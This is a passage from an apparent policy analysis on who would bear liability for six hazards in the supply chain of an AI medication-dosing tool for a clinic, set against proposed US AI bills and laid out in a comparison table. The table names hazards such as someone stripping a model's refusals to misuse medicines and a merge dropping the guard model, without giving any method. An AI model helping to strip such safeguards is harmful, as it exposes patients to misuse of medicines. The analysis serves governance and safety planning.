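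*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger proposals that were in circulation by early December. All three would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

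These proposals could make someone responsible for the most severe hazards of a release, at least when the developers are within reach of US law. They concern advanced models, so none of them would cover a volunteer's dose table.

### The clinic's hazards under each option

The table shows who would answer for six hazards under each division of responsibility. It counts dataset makers and adapters among the parties that answer for what they control, and assumes the university takes on the modest coordinator's role. "Nobody" marks a gap, and several names in one cell mean that duties overlap.

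| Hazard | Base developer answers | Last commercial party answers | Each answers for what it controls | University coordinates | Shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone strips the refusals to misuse medicines | Company | Nobody | Company for the release, the misuser for the act | University, for its own version only | Tester can warn; nobody has to act |
| Training weakens the refusals | Company, which can test beforehand but not repair | Firm | University and firm | University | Tester, if it picks this model |
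| The dose table contains an error | Nobody | Firm, and every other firm separately | Volunteers, university and firm | University | A shared pharmacist |
| The merge drops the guard model and the warnings | Company, which never sees the merge | Firm | Hobbyist and firm | Nobody, unless the hobbyist registers | Nobody |
| Parents get doses that no nurse has approved | Nobody | Firm | Firm and clinic | Nobody | Nobody |
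| A correction doesn't reach other firms | Nobody | Nobody | Volunteers and host | University, for registered users | A shared warning service |

Only dividing responsibility by control gives every hazard an owner, and each hazard gets at least two. Some overlap is useful, but not if the volunteers and the firm each leave the checking to the other. This approach also depends on the volunteers and the hobbyist, who have the least money.

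A combination could deal with both problems by making the owners responsible in a set order. For the dose table, the volunteers would have to state whether a pharmacist had read it, which takes one sentence. A shared fund would pay for the reading. The firm couldn't launch until it had seen the pharmacist's name and which version they had checked, or had tested every drug itself. It would compensate the family if all of this failed. This arrangement wouldn't stop a stranger from removing the model's refusals and running it at home. The company's tests before release remain the main protection against that hazard.
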